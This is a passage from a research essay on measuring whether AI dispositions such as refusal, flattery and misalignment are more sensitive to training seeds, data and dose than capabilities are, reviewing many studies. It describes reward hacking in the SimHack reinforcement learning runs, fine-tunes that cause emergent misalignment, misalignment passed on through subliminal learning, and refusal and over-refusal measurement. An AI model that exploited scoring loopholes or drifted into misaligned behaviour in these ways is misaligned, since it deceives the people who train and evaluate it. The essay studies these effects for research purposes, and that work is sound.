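Two models from one pretraining run share both a seed and a training history, and either could explain why their profiles agree. Chang and colleagues therefore pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, then applied the usual post-training. If the shared seed explained the agreement, these models should have matched the original's profile almost perfectly. Their average correlation was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 between models trained with different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 between models from a single pretraining run.

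Two further runs combined the initial weights of one seed with the data order of another. Runs that shared only their initial weights had a correlation of 0.822, as did runs that shared only their data order. Runs that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823. These experiments used one data recipe and only a few pretrained models, but they agree well with the rounding results. By the end of pretraining, a rerun with the same seed differs from the original almost as much as a run with a new seed does.

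The pretraining run dominates the profile when the post-training data stay the same, but changing those data can still alter it a great deal. When the researchers replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, models from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558 across the two versions.

### How the judge affects the spread

Human labels showed that WildGuard missed many refusals. In an audit of 400 responses from the 150 models to adversarial prompts, WildGuard classified 55% as compliance, while two of the researchers, who could not see its labels, classified only 30% that way.

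These errors could have produced the high correlations, because two models from the same pretraining run write nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, the same two researchers labeled another 1,200 responses, from four models. By their labels, the correlation within a pretraining run exceeded the correlation between runs by 0.156, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203. The judge's errors therefore didn't create the pattern, although they may have exaggerated it.

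The effect on the spread of the overall rate is harder to determine. To correct the rates, Chang and colleagues multiply them by the share of the judge's compliance labels that humans confirm, about 0.53. This lowers the average compliance rate from 52.8% to 27.8% and would shrink the spread from 3.4 points to about 1.8. But if the judge mislabels a fixed share of refusals as compliance in every model (about 37%, to match the audit), a one-point difference in true compliance shows up as only 0.61 points in the judge's labels, and the true spread is about 5.6 points. The audit has fewer than three responses per model, far too few to decide between these assumptions. An algebra test with an answer key needs no such correction, so the choice of assumption alone could change the ratio of the compliance spread to the algebra spread by a factor of three.

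### The missing capability profiles

The researchers in the 150-model study did not run a matching analysis of capabilities, such as correlating the models' answers to thousands of algebra or history questions, so the study doesn't show whether 0.811 is unusually low. They did score the pretrained models on an average of ten benchmarks, mainly to check their reruns, and this average had a standard deviation of 0.58 points across seeds.

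The 2.7 points that pretraining contributes to the refusal rate are almost five times these 0.58 points, but this ratio is not a fair measure of relative sensitivity because it again compares one disposition with an average of many capabilities. If the ten benchmarks varied independently and equally, each would have a spread of about 1.8 points (0.58 times the square root of 10), and the ratio would be 1.5. The capability scores also come from before post-training and the refusal rates from after it. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their post-trained models, so other researchers could test the capabilities of the same models after post-training.

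There is some evidence that capability profiles also change with the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and analyzed ten runs of each. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outliers among the fifty runs. Both outliers were models of the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce).

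The individual answers were much less consistent. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. With four equally common options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. They can still have the same accuracy if each gets different questions right. This resembles the refusal results, in which the profile changes a lot and the average changes much less. However, the kappa isn't comparable to the corrected correlations, because it is calculated from single answers and includes noise that the correlations leave out.

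The same fifty runs also allow a comparison with a disposition, gender bias. Scores on tests of gender bias, such as how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small, poorly made tests more than real differences in bias. If so, the variation comes mostly from the measurement, and counting it as spread would make the disposition look more sensitive than it is.

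Capability benchmark scores can also vary with the seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that a new initialization or data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. These models are about the same size as those in the 150-model study, and the swings are similar in size to the 3.4-point standard deviation in refusal rates, although a swing between runs is usually larger than a standard deviation.

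More such figures probably exist but are unpublished. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trained most of its configurations with three seeds and tested them on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, but its main results give only the averages. Publishing the score of each run would require no new runs and would let others calculate the spread for each subject.

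### Repeated fine-tunes

Fine-tuning studies can use more seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness, the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, harmfulness was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

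This gap seems to come from tests with randomly sampled responses, so sampling noise explains part of it. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points. The highest and lowest of five runs are typically 2.3 standard deviations apart, so a 9-point gap suggests a total standard deviation of 3.9 points. Removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. But this was the widest gap in the experiment, so the usual standard deviation must be smaller. Fraser and colleagues did not measure how much any capability varied between the same models.

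Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured both kinds of trait. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and initially tried to improve accuracy with better data. Eventually they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and accuracy changed more than it had with any of the data changes. The spreads in the last column are calculated from their figures.

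| Trait | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 68.7% | 76.4% | 4.4 points |
| Logic score | 56.2% | 35.6% | 54.0% | 11.3 points |
| Missing answer line | 10% | 41% | 3% | 20.2 points |
| Greek in the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The prompts asked for the answer on a specific final line, and the third row shows how often the model left that line out. Both this omission rate and the choice of language for reasoning measure dispositions. Across the same three models, the spread in the omission rate was 4.6 times the spread in accuracy, while the choice of language did not vary at all, giving a ratio of 0. A researcher who had measured only one of them could have concluded that dispositions are more sensitive than capabilities, or less, depending on which one they measured.

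The language result has at least two possible explanations. All the reasoning examples in the fine-tuning data were meant to teach the same habit, so the random seed may have had little effect. The score was also at its maximum, which could have hidden small differences between runs.

The logic score may not measure capability alone. In the test, the model labels each statement true, false or unknown. In one configuration, a new seed lowered the share of true statements labeled correctly from 85% to 17%, because the model labeled them "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a loss of ability. But that shift alone should also have raised the score on unknown statements, and they report that scores on the other two classes didn't change. In signal detection terms, the model had become worse at telling true statements from unknown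 ones. With a record of every answer, a researcher could measure the model's tendency to answer "unknown" separately from its ability to tell the classes apart, as with refusals.

Three runs are also too few to estimate a spread well. Two of these runs had nearly identical accuracy and the third was far lower, so it isn't clear whether such a low result happens one time in three or one in twenty. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

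### When a behavior appears during reinforcement learning

Seeds can also change when a behavior appears. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs covering 33 training recipes. The models practiced coding problems whose scoring had deliberate loopholes. Exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem is called reward hacking, and the researchers defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's responses were hacks.

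Onset varied between runs of the same recipe. The researchers had ten runs for each of eight recipes, and repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 23.5% on average. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, this implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 40% of the typical onset. A plausible reason is a feedback loop in which a model happens to sample a successful hack, training makes hacks more likely, and the model then samples more of them.

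The spread in hacking rates across seeds therefore depends heavily on when a researcher measures them. Suppose the rate climbs from 10% to 90% over 20 steps, starting at step 100 in one run and at step 120 in another. The two models hack equally often at steps 90 and 150, but differ by 80 points at step 120. A skill that a model acquires abruptly would show the same pattern. Deng and colleagues also recorded the share of correct solutions at each step, so their data could show whether the timing of honest solutions varies as much as the timing of hacks.

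### Spread near a boundary

A similar peak can appear when a researcher changes a training setting instead of waiting for more steps. Return to the invented recipe under which a run ends with a refusal rate of either 80% or 40%. If a share $q$ of runs ends at 80%, the spread is

$$\sigma = 40\sqrt{q(1-q)} \text{ points}$$

When every run has the same outcome, the spread is 0. It is 8.7 points when 5% of runs end at 80%, and peaks at 20 points when half do. If a training setting gradually raises $q$ from 0 to 1, the spread rises and then falls, even though the two possible outcomes stay the same.

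*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) found a peak of this kind in preference optimization. Pollanen varied β, which scales how strongly the training objective responds to the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The score for each trait measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct response than an incorrect one on a few test questions. In Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, the logic score was positive only in a narrow band around β = 0.01. Near the edges of that band, two seeds could give scores with opposite signs, and the variance between seeds was highest at β = 0.006.

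At that value, Pollanen trained both Mistral-7B and another open-weight model, LLaMA-2-7B, with five seeds. In Mistral-7B, the sycophancy score (resistance to a user's false claims) had a standard deviation of 0.88, about seven times the 0.13 for logic. In LLaMA-2-7B, both standard deviations were around 0.02, with sycophancy's slightly smaller. The test had only three questions on logic and two on sycophancy, so these figures are weak evidence about either trait in general. They do show that, in the same experiment, the ratio of sycophancy's standard deviation to logic's can be large in one model and below 1 in another.

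A comparison at a single setting may thus measure a disposition at its boundary and a capability far from its own, or the reverse. Repeating the seeds at several settings, such as five values of β, would show where each trait's spread peaks, provided the settings are close enough together to detect a narrow peak. The researcher could then compare the traits' peak spreads, and separately compare their spreads at settings away from the peaks.

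## Changing the data and adding small fine-tunes

A new random seed doesn't target any particular disposition or capability, but a dataset's content affects some traits more than others. A hundred examples of polite disagreement put a lot of pressure on a model's tendency to flatter and hardly any on its algebra skills, while a hundred worked equations do the reverse. Using the same number of examples therefore doesn't put equal pressure on each trait.

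Two studies, one targeting dispositions and the other capabilities, show how much the choice of target matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining text. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents. The documents also lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by about 4 points. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on tasks with checkable answers. Training Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, on school mathematics raised its accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, while the share of unsafe prompts that drew a harmful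 response went from 5.1% to 6.9%.

The disposition changed about six times as much as the capability in the first study and about a twelfth as much in the second. In both studies, the trait that the data addressed changed more.

### Crossing the data with the traits

A fair test has to fine-tune the model separately on data aimed at the disposition, data aimed at the capability, and data aimed at neither, and measure both traits after each fine-tune. Here are invented shifts, in percentage points, from three such fine-tunes of one model.

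| Training data | Flattery rate | Algebra accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at flattery | 24 | 3 |
| Aimed at algebra | 4 | 16 |
| Neutral | 3 | 2 |

Someone who ran only the first fine-tune would report a ratio of 8, and someone who ran only the second would report 0.25. Let $S(t \mid x)$ be the average size of the shift in trait $t$ after training on data $x$, where $d$ is the disposition, $c$ the capability and $n$ neutral data. The crossed design gives three fairer ratios:

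$$R_{\text{target}} = \frac{S(d \mid d)}{S(c \mid c)}, \qquad R_{\text{side}} = \frac{S(d \mid c)}{S(c \mid d)}, \qquad R_{\text{neutral}} = \frac{S(d \mid n)}{S(c \mid n)}$$

In the table, the three ratios are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.5, so flattery is only slightly more sensitive than algebra. The ratios could also diverge. If $R_{\text{target}}$ were 1 and $R_{\text{side}}$ were 5, dispositions would be no easier than capabilities to change on purpose but much easier to change by accident, which is probably what worries developers most.

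The targeted data should include examples meant to improve each disposition or capability and examples meant to worsen it. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI systems, in the same quantity (about 1% of the pretraining text). Before post-training, the good examples lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, but the bad ones raised it only to 51%. A researcher who had tried only the bad examples might have concluded that this disposition hardly responds to data. Similarly, correct algebra solutions may do little for a model that already solves most of the problems, while incorrect ones could make it much worse.

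### Data that should not matter

One neutral change is to train on a different random subset of the same data. The subsets differ only by chance, so the test should measure the spread of results across them, as with seeds.

Even random subsets don't disturb all traits equally. Suppose 1% of a large fine-tuning set teaches refusal and 25% teaches mathematics. A random thousand examples will contain about 10 refusals, with a standard deviation of 3 (about 31%), and about 250 mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 14 (about 5%). If refusal then varies more between runs than mathematical ability does, its rarity in the data could be the reason. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the number of examples of each kind the same in every subset.

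The other option is unrelated text, but text that is really unrelated to a disposition is hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers people posted to chemistry questions online. One dataset contained the answer with the most votes for each question, and the other the answer with the fewest. Both datasets made the models' answers on other subjects more misaligned, but the one with unpopular answers had a larger effect.

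Training on text from another model can also pass on that model's traits, even when the text seems unrelated to them. This is called subliminal learning. In a well-known example, a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the responses itself and the teacher only scores the tokens. It also found that training on good answers, on almost any task and topic, restored alignment in models that earlier fine-tuning had misaligned. Ordinary helpful data can therefore undo a recent change in a model's disposition.

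I would fine-tune on several neutral datasets from different sources and report the results for each separately. If flattery changes by 3 points after fine-tuning on one dataset and by 15 after another, the second was probably not neutral.

### A difference that appears only after more training

Sometimes the effect of a dataset stays hidden until a later stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly pretrained model with a billion parameters, which had seen about 49 billion tokens, and made six copies, or branches. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens from a different source:

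- ordinary web text
- web text selected by a different filter
- writing about norms and model behavior
- safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts)
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through identical supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and identical preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of responses.

After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. The two branches were also within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. Preference optimization, which targeted helpfulness rather than safety, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text branch but only 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. Only the educational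 text gave similar protection, and less consistently across the sets of harmful requests.

A branch trained on both safety text and filtered web text lost about 21 points if the safety text came last and about 36 if it came first. The protection also shrank when the 500-million-token window was smaller relative to the model's earlier training. It was 9.1 points (on a slightly different set of prompts) when the window equaled 1% of that training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about half a point at 0.01%.

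The three seeds varied only the later stages, not the final pretraining window, so chance in that window could account for some of the 8.2 points. Chance is unlikely to account for all of them, because Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, Pythia-1B, and found losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points.

A further control, with no extra window, lost 37.8 points of refusal. The 500 million tokens of ordinary web text had therefore prevented 5.6 points of loss, two-thirds as much as the safety text prevented beyond that. A researcher who compared the safety-text branch only with this control would have credited the safety text with preventing nearly 14 points of loss.

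### Capability at the same endpoints

After preference optimization, the web-text branch averaged 41.1% on four capability benchmarks and the safety-text branch averaged 40.2%. This 0.9-point gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning, so preference optimization hardly widened the difference in capability, although it widened the difference in refusal by 8.2 points.

The experiment was not set up to find a matching difference in capability, even though the asymmetry looks large. Preference optimization removed a lot of refusal but hardly any capability. The safety-text branch's average capability score was 40.0% before it and 40.2% after. The branches can't differ in how much of a skill they lose if neither loses any. They also had little capability to lose. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, they scored 25.8% and 25.2%, about what guessing would give.

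The study also lacks the crossed comparison. One branch trained on mathematical text, but the study does not report measuring whether this branch later kept its mathematical skill better than the others did. Recency is also a confound, because the models had only learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning.

The effect also did not extend to dispositions in general. The branches ranked differently on sycophancy depending on the scoring method, and tests of personality and values showed no consistent pattern. The branch that kept more refusal also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that its threshold for refusing had changed, not its ability to recognize harm. I think the study establishes a hidden difference in refusal but neither supports nor contradicts a general asymmetry.

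Capabilities can hide differences of this kind too. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text mixed with various amounts of text about music. They then trained each model on the music text until it stopped improving. By then, all the models were about equally good at predicting music text, but after fine-tuning on chemistry text, those that had seen music text during pretraining had lost less of this skill.

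These models had also seen more music text in total. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues held the total constant, and early exposure still improved retention, although it made the models worse at music initially. They argue that early exposure lets a model store the skill in features that the later fine-tuning data don't activate, so later training doesn't change them. They prove this for a simple linear network. Feng and colleagues report prediction error, while Lu and colleagues report points of refusal, so we can't tell from these two studies which kind of trait has larger hidden differences.

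### Distance from the training data

Each test question in *Alignment Pretraining* describes a situation, such as an AI system designing its successor, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and acts well, averaging about 2,800 per question. The other 1,503 questions had no such documents, and misaligned choices on them still fell from 40% to 6%. But these questions had the same format as the first group and covered similar subjects.

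The capability benchmarks tested things like school science, arithmetic and physical common sense, and none was nearly as close to the documents. Even so, when the documents were present throughout pretraining, the model's score fell from 85% to 74% on an easy science test and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical reasoning. The average drop was only four points because other scores barely changed. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat pretraining with other seeds, so chance may have contributed to the drops.

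OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a larger model, similar to o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of the documents about good behavior, trained another on the same amount about bad behavior, and gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without safety training. On the original test questions, the copies came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In ordinary chats and in tasks where the model acts as an agent, the good and bad documents didn't have consistently different effects. The three copies also didn't differ significantly on a graduate-level science test or in competitive programming.

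So if the researchers had compared the original questions with the programming test, they would have found that the disposition moved and the capability didn't. If they had compared the agent tasks with the programming test, they would have found that neither moved. The first comparison confuses the type of trait with the distance between the training data and the test. A fair test needs all four of these cells:

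| Distance from the documents | Disposition | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Choosing an action in a story about an AI | Recalling facts that the documents state |
| Far | Cheating on a coding task | Competitive programming |

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to measure distance. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on a test prompt $x$ and record its internal activations $h(x)$, a long list of numbers, at a middle layer. They do the same for the training prompts and compute the average, $\bar h$. The distance is

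$$\mathrm{dist}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \bar h\big)$$

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned models on harmful data and scored how malicious their answers were. Prompts farther from the training data drew less malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the layer that worked best.

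A researcher could compute this distance for the test items of both traits and compare only items at similar distances. A pilot experiment could answer the open question of whether shifts in capability also shrink with distance.

Topic alone can be a misleading measure of how far a test prompt is from the training data. Askin and colleagues crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For a model trained on bad medical advice, a request for financial advice may therefore be a nearer test than a request to summarize a medical text.

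### How form can create or remove an effect

The size of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that narrow fine-tuning can cause, depends heavily on features of the data that seem irrelevant.

Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but not their content. For example, they turned a bad answer about eligibility to donate blood into a computer function that returns the same answer. Training on the data as code produced 52.5% less misalignment, on average, than training on the same content as advice. The test questions resembled requests for advice, so the format probably matters in part because it changes how closely the training data resembles the test.

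Answer length can also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They used only one base model and eight questions to test for misalignment, but anyone comparing how quickly dispositions and skills recover should match answer lengths first.

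A fine-tune can also make the test invalid. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. The model's rate of harmful responses to unsafe prompts apparently rose from 27% to 49%. But the researchers found that many responses from models trained this way were just single letters, and the automated judge had labeled many of these unsafe. The fine-tune had damaged the model's ability to write free-form answers, and the judge recorded this as a change in disposition.

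Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, is probably the study with the strongest controls. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, using only items on subjects other than the training subject, and excluded incoherent responses from the scores. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself explains the effect.

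They also measured capability, using tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. In Llama-3.3-70B, misbehavior rose on average by 31% of the distance between its starting level and the maximum, while capability fell by 1.7 points. In six of the eight models, capability changed by no more than 1.7 points.

This comes closer to a crossed design than the other studies do, but the capability column is incomplete. Each model's figure is an average over three tests and thirteen datasets, so gains and losses can cancel. One dataset contained wrong answers in mathematics and another contained wrong answers in science, and both could have served as data aimed at a capability. Because the researchers were studying effects outside the training subject, they excluded the mathematics test for the first dataset and the science test for the second from their cross-domain comparisons, but $R_{\text{target}}$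 requires those results. They also trained each combination with only one seed.

For the crossed design, the flattery data and the algebra data should have the same format, such as chat questions with answers of about 80 words. Repeating both in a second format would show whether the ratio depends on the format.

### Matching the dose

Once the data match in form and distance, the researcher has to decide what counts as an equal amount of training on each dataset. Suppose one fine-tune teaches flattery and another teaches a puzzle with invented rules. The flattery run always stops after 100 steps, when it has raised the flattery rate by 20 points. These invented numbers illustrate what happens under different rules for stopping the puzzle run.

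| What the two runs have in common | Puzzle run stops at | Gain in puzzle accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 100 steps | 5 points | 4 |
| Distance from the original model | 150 steps | 10 points | 2 |
| Training loss cut in half | 400 steps | 25 points | 0.8 |

Training every model for the same number of steps is the easiest approach to arrange, and it shows what a fixed amount of training does to a model, which is useful in practice. But the same number of steps can affect models very differently. Of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, one, Qwen3.8-27B, showed almost no misalignment after any of the thirteen fine-tunes. They suggest that LoRA may have had less influence on this model because it left an important part of the network unchanged in 48 of the 64 layers. The model's capability scores also hardly changed, so the fine-tuning may have had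 a weaker effect on the whole model, rather than its disposition being harder to change.

Matching fine-tunes on training loss comes closer to matching how much the model has learned from the data. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose by roughly the same amount each time training loss halved. When they varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset, no schedule gave clearly better alignment at the same or lower loss. Loss therefore seems to be a good summary of the dose for a given model and dataset. It is less useful for comparing datasets, because a loss of 0.5 may be easy to reach on formulaic flattery and impossible on varied algebra solutions. Halving the starting loss is a fairer target, but some of the loss comes from wording that no model could predict.

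Distance from the original model can mean the change in the weights, $\lVert W' - W \rVert / \lVert W \rVert$, or the change in the probabilities that the model gives to responses. Lu and colleagues found that preference optimization changed the weights of their web-text and safety-text branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so a smaller weight change can't explain why the safety-text branch kept more refusal. A researcher who uses response probabilities should compute them on prompts unrelated to both traits. If the prompts are requests that the model might refuse, matching the distance would remove part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

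Matching by performance on the fine-tuning task works only for side effects. Lu and colleagues used it when they trained two branches with reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. The method doesn't work for $R_{\text{target}}$, because if a researcher trains one model until its flattery rate has risen by 20 points and another until its puzzle accuracy has risen by 20 points, the ratio is 1 by construction.

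Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for a version of this rule for safety research in general. Many studies of fine-tuning and safety choose the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and other settings more or less arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings and stopping point that give the highest accuracy on the fine-tuning task, as someone who wanted to use the model would.

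The length of training can change the verdict. Across the four models tested and several datasets, harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common. By the fifth pass, when accuracy was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. A researcher who stopped after one pass would conclude that harmless fine-tuning damages safety, but might find no damage after training to peak accuracy. The choice of test prompts also mattered. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

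Anchoring to accuracy makes sense for a developer who wants to know how safe the finished product will be, but it biases a comparison of sensitivities. The researcher picks the checkpoint with the best capability score out of twenty (four settings and five passes) and accepts whatever disposition score comes with it, so the measured capability gain is partly luck. Choosing the checkpoint on one half of the test questions and measuring the gain on the other half removes that luck. Saving checkpoints throughout both runs and plotting each trait's shift against steps, loss and distance is better still. If the disposition's curve lies above the capability's on all three plots, the choice of dose can't explain the difference.

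## Matching the granularity of the measurements

Even when two fine-tunes match in data and dose, capability tests usually score the resulting models more finely than disposition tests. MMLU has 14,042 questions and an answer key. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10. A judge labels each answer as misaligned or not. These differences can make one trait look more sensitive than another even if both change by the same amount.

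### Averages over many parts

MMLU covers 57 subjects. Suppose the score in each subject has a spread of 4 points across runs, and the scores vary independently. The average of $K$ independent scores with equal spread has $1/\sqrt{K}$ of that spread, so the average over 57 subjects has a spread of about 0.53 points. If a model's flattery rate also has a spread of 4 points, it will look about 7.5 times as unstable as the MMLU average, even though it varies as much as the score in any one subject.

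Real subjects are not independent, because a run that turns out better at physics will probably be better at chemistry too. If each part has a spread of $\sigma$ and every pair of parts has a correlation of $\rho$, the spread of the average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

For 57 subjects, even a weak correlation removes most of the effect.

| Correlation between subjects | How many times steadier the average is than one subject |
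|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

The number of questions matters for the same reason as the number of subjects. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. Accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect with 100 questions, had a standard deviation of 2.15 points across the ten models. The standard deviation was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions about how a scene continues. Both tests measure capabilities, yet COPA looks ten times as sensitive as HellaSwag. Since HellaSwag has about 100 times as many questions, the square-root rule predicts roughly a tenfold difference from test length alone.

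Averaging may reduce the spread of disposition scores less than that of capability scores. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehavior with 3,202 test items, roughly 400 per behavior. They tested 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset. After they removed the average effect of each dataset, a single common factor accounted for 77.5% of the variation in how much the eight behaviors shifted. With correlations this strong, the average of the eight shifts has nearly 90% of the spread of a single behavior's shift, compared with 35% if the behaviors had varied independently.

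Those correlations describe how eight models respond to fine-tuning, and the behaviors might be less closely linked across runs of one recipe. But if dispositions move together while school subjects move separately, averaging will make capabilities look steadier than dispositions even when individual subjects and dispositions are equally sensitive. The ratio $R_{\text{spread}}$ avoids this problem if the researcher calculates the spread of each subject's score and then averages the 57 spreads, instead of calculating the spread of the average score.

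### Yes/no scores near a cutoff

Scoring each answer as a yes or a no can have the opposite effect and exaggerate small changes. Suppose a researcher records only which of two responses to a request, a refusal or a helpful answer, a model is more likely to give. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines a continuous score for the same preference, the refusal margin:

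$$m = \ln P(\text{refusal}) - \ln P(\text{helpful answer})$$

The recorded choice is "refusal" when the margin $m$ is above 0 and "helpful" when it is below. If the margin is roughly normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then zero is two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, and the margin is negative in 25% of runs. The recorded choice therefore has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

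The underlying preference hardly varies between runs. If the model always gives one of these two responses, its probability of refusing is between 48% and 62% in about two-thirds of the runs. This is a spread of 7 points, which the cutoff makes look six times as large.

The next table keeps the spread of the margin at 0.3 and changes only its average.

| Average margin | Runs that record the other choice | Spread of the recorded choice | Spread of the probability |
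|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 43 points | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 5% | 21 points | 7 points |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 2 | almost none | almost 0 | 3 points |

A test of borderline requests could therefore make refusal look very unstable, while a test of easy algebra questions, on which the model strongly prefers the right answer, would show no variation. This could happen even if the margins on both tests had the same spread. If the requests were clear-cut and the algebra questions borderline, algebra ability would look less stable than refusal.

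Cutoffs can also hide changes. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and nine sometimes complied only partially. A fine-tune that turned full answers into partial ones could leave such a model's refusal rate unchanged.

### Sudden jumps in ability

The same issue arose when researchers reported "emergent abilities", which small models seemed to lack completely and which appeared suddenly above a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring had created most of these jumps. Of the emergent abilities others identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the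 highest probability.

Their explanation for exact matching is simple. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, independently, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability

$$A = p^L$$

For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, raising the per-digit accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the exact-match score from 3% to 59%. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic and found that accuracy jumped with model size, while the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

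By the same formula, a small change in $p$ changes the score by $Lp^{L-1}$ times as much, so exact matching also changes the spread across runs. For five tokens, this factor is 3.3 at $p = 0.9$ but only 0.04 at $p = 0.3$. Exact matching can therefore make a capability look several times more sensitive than its token probabilities, or almost hide real differences between runs.

Some jumps remain even with continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints by the probability of the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance still began to rise only after pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

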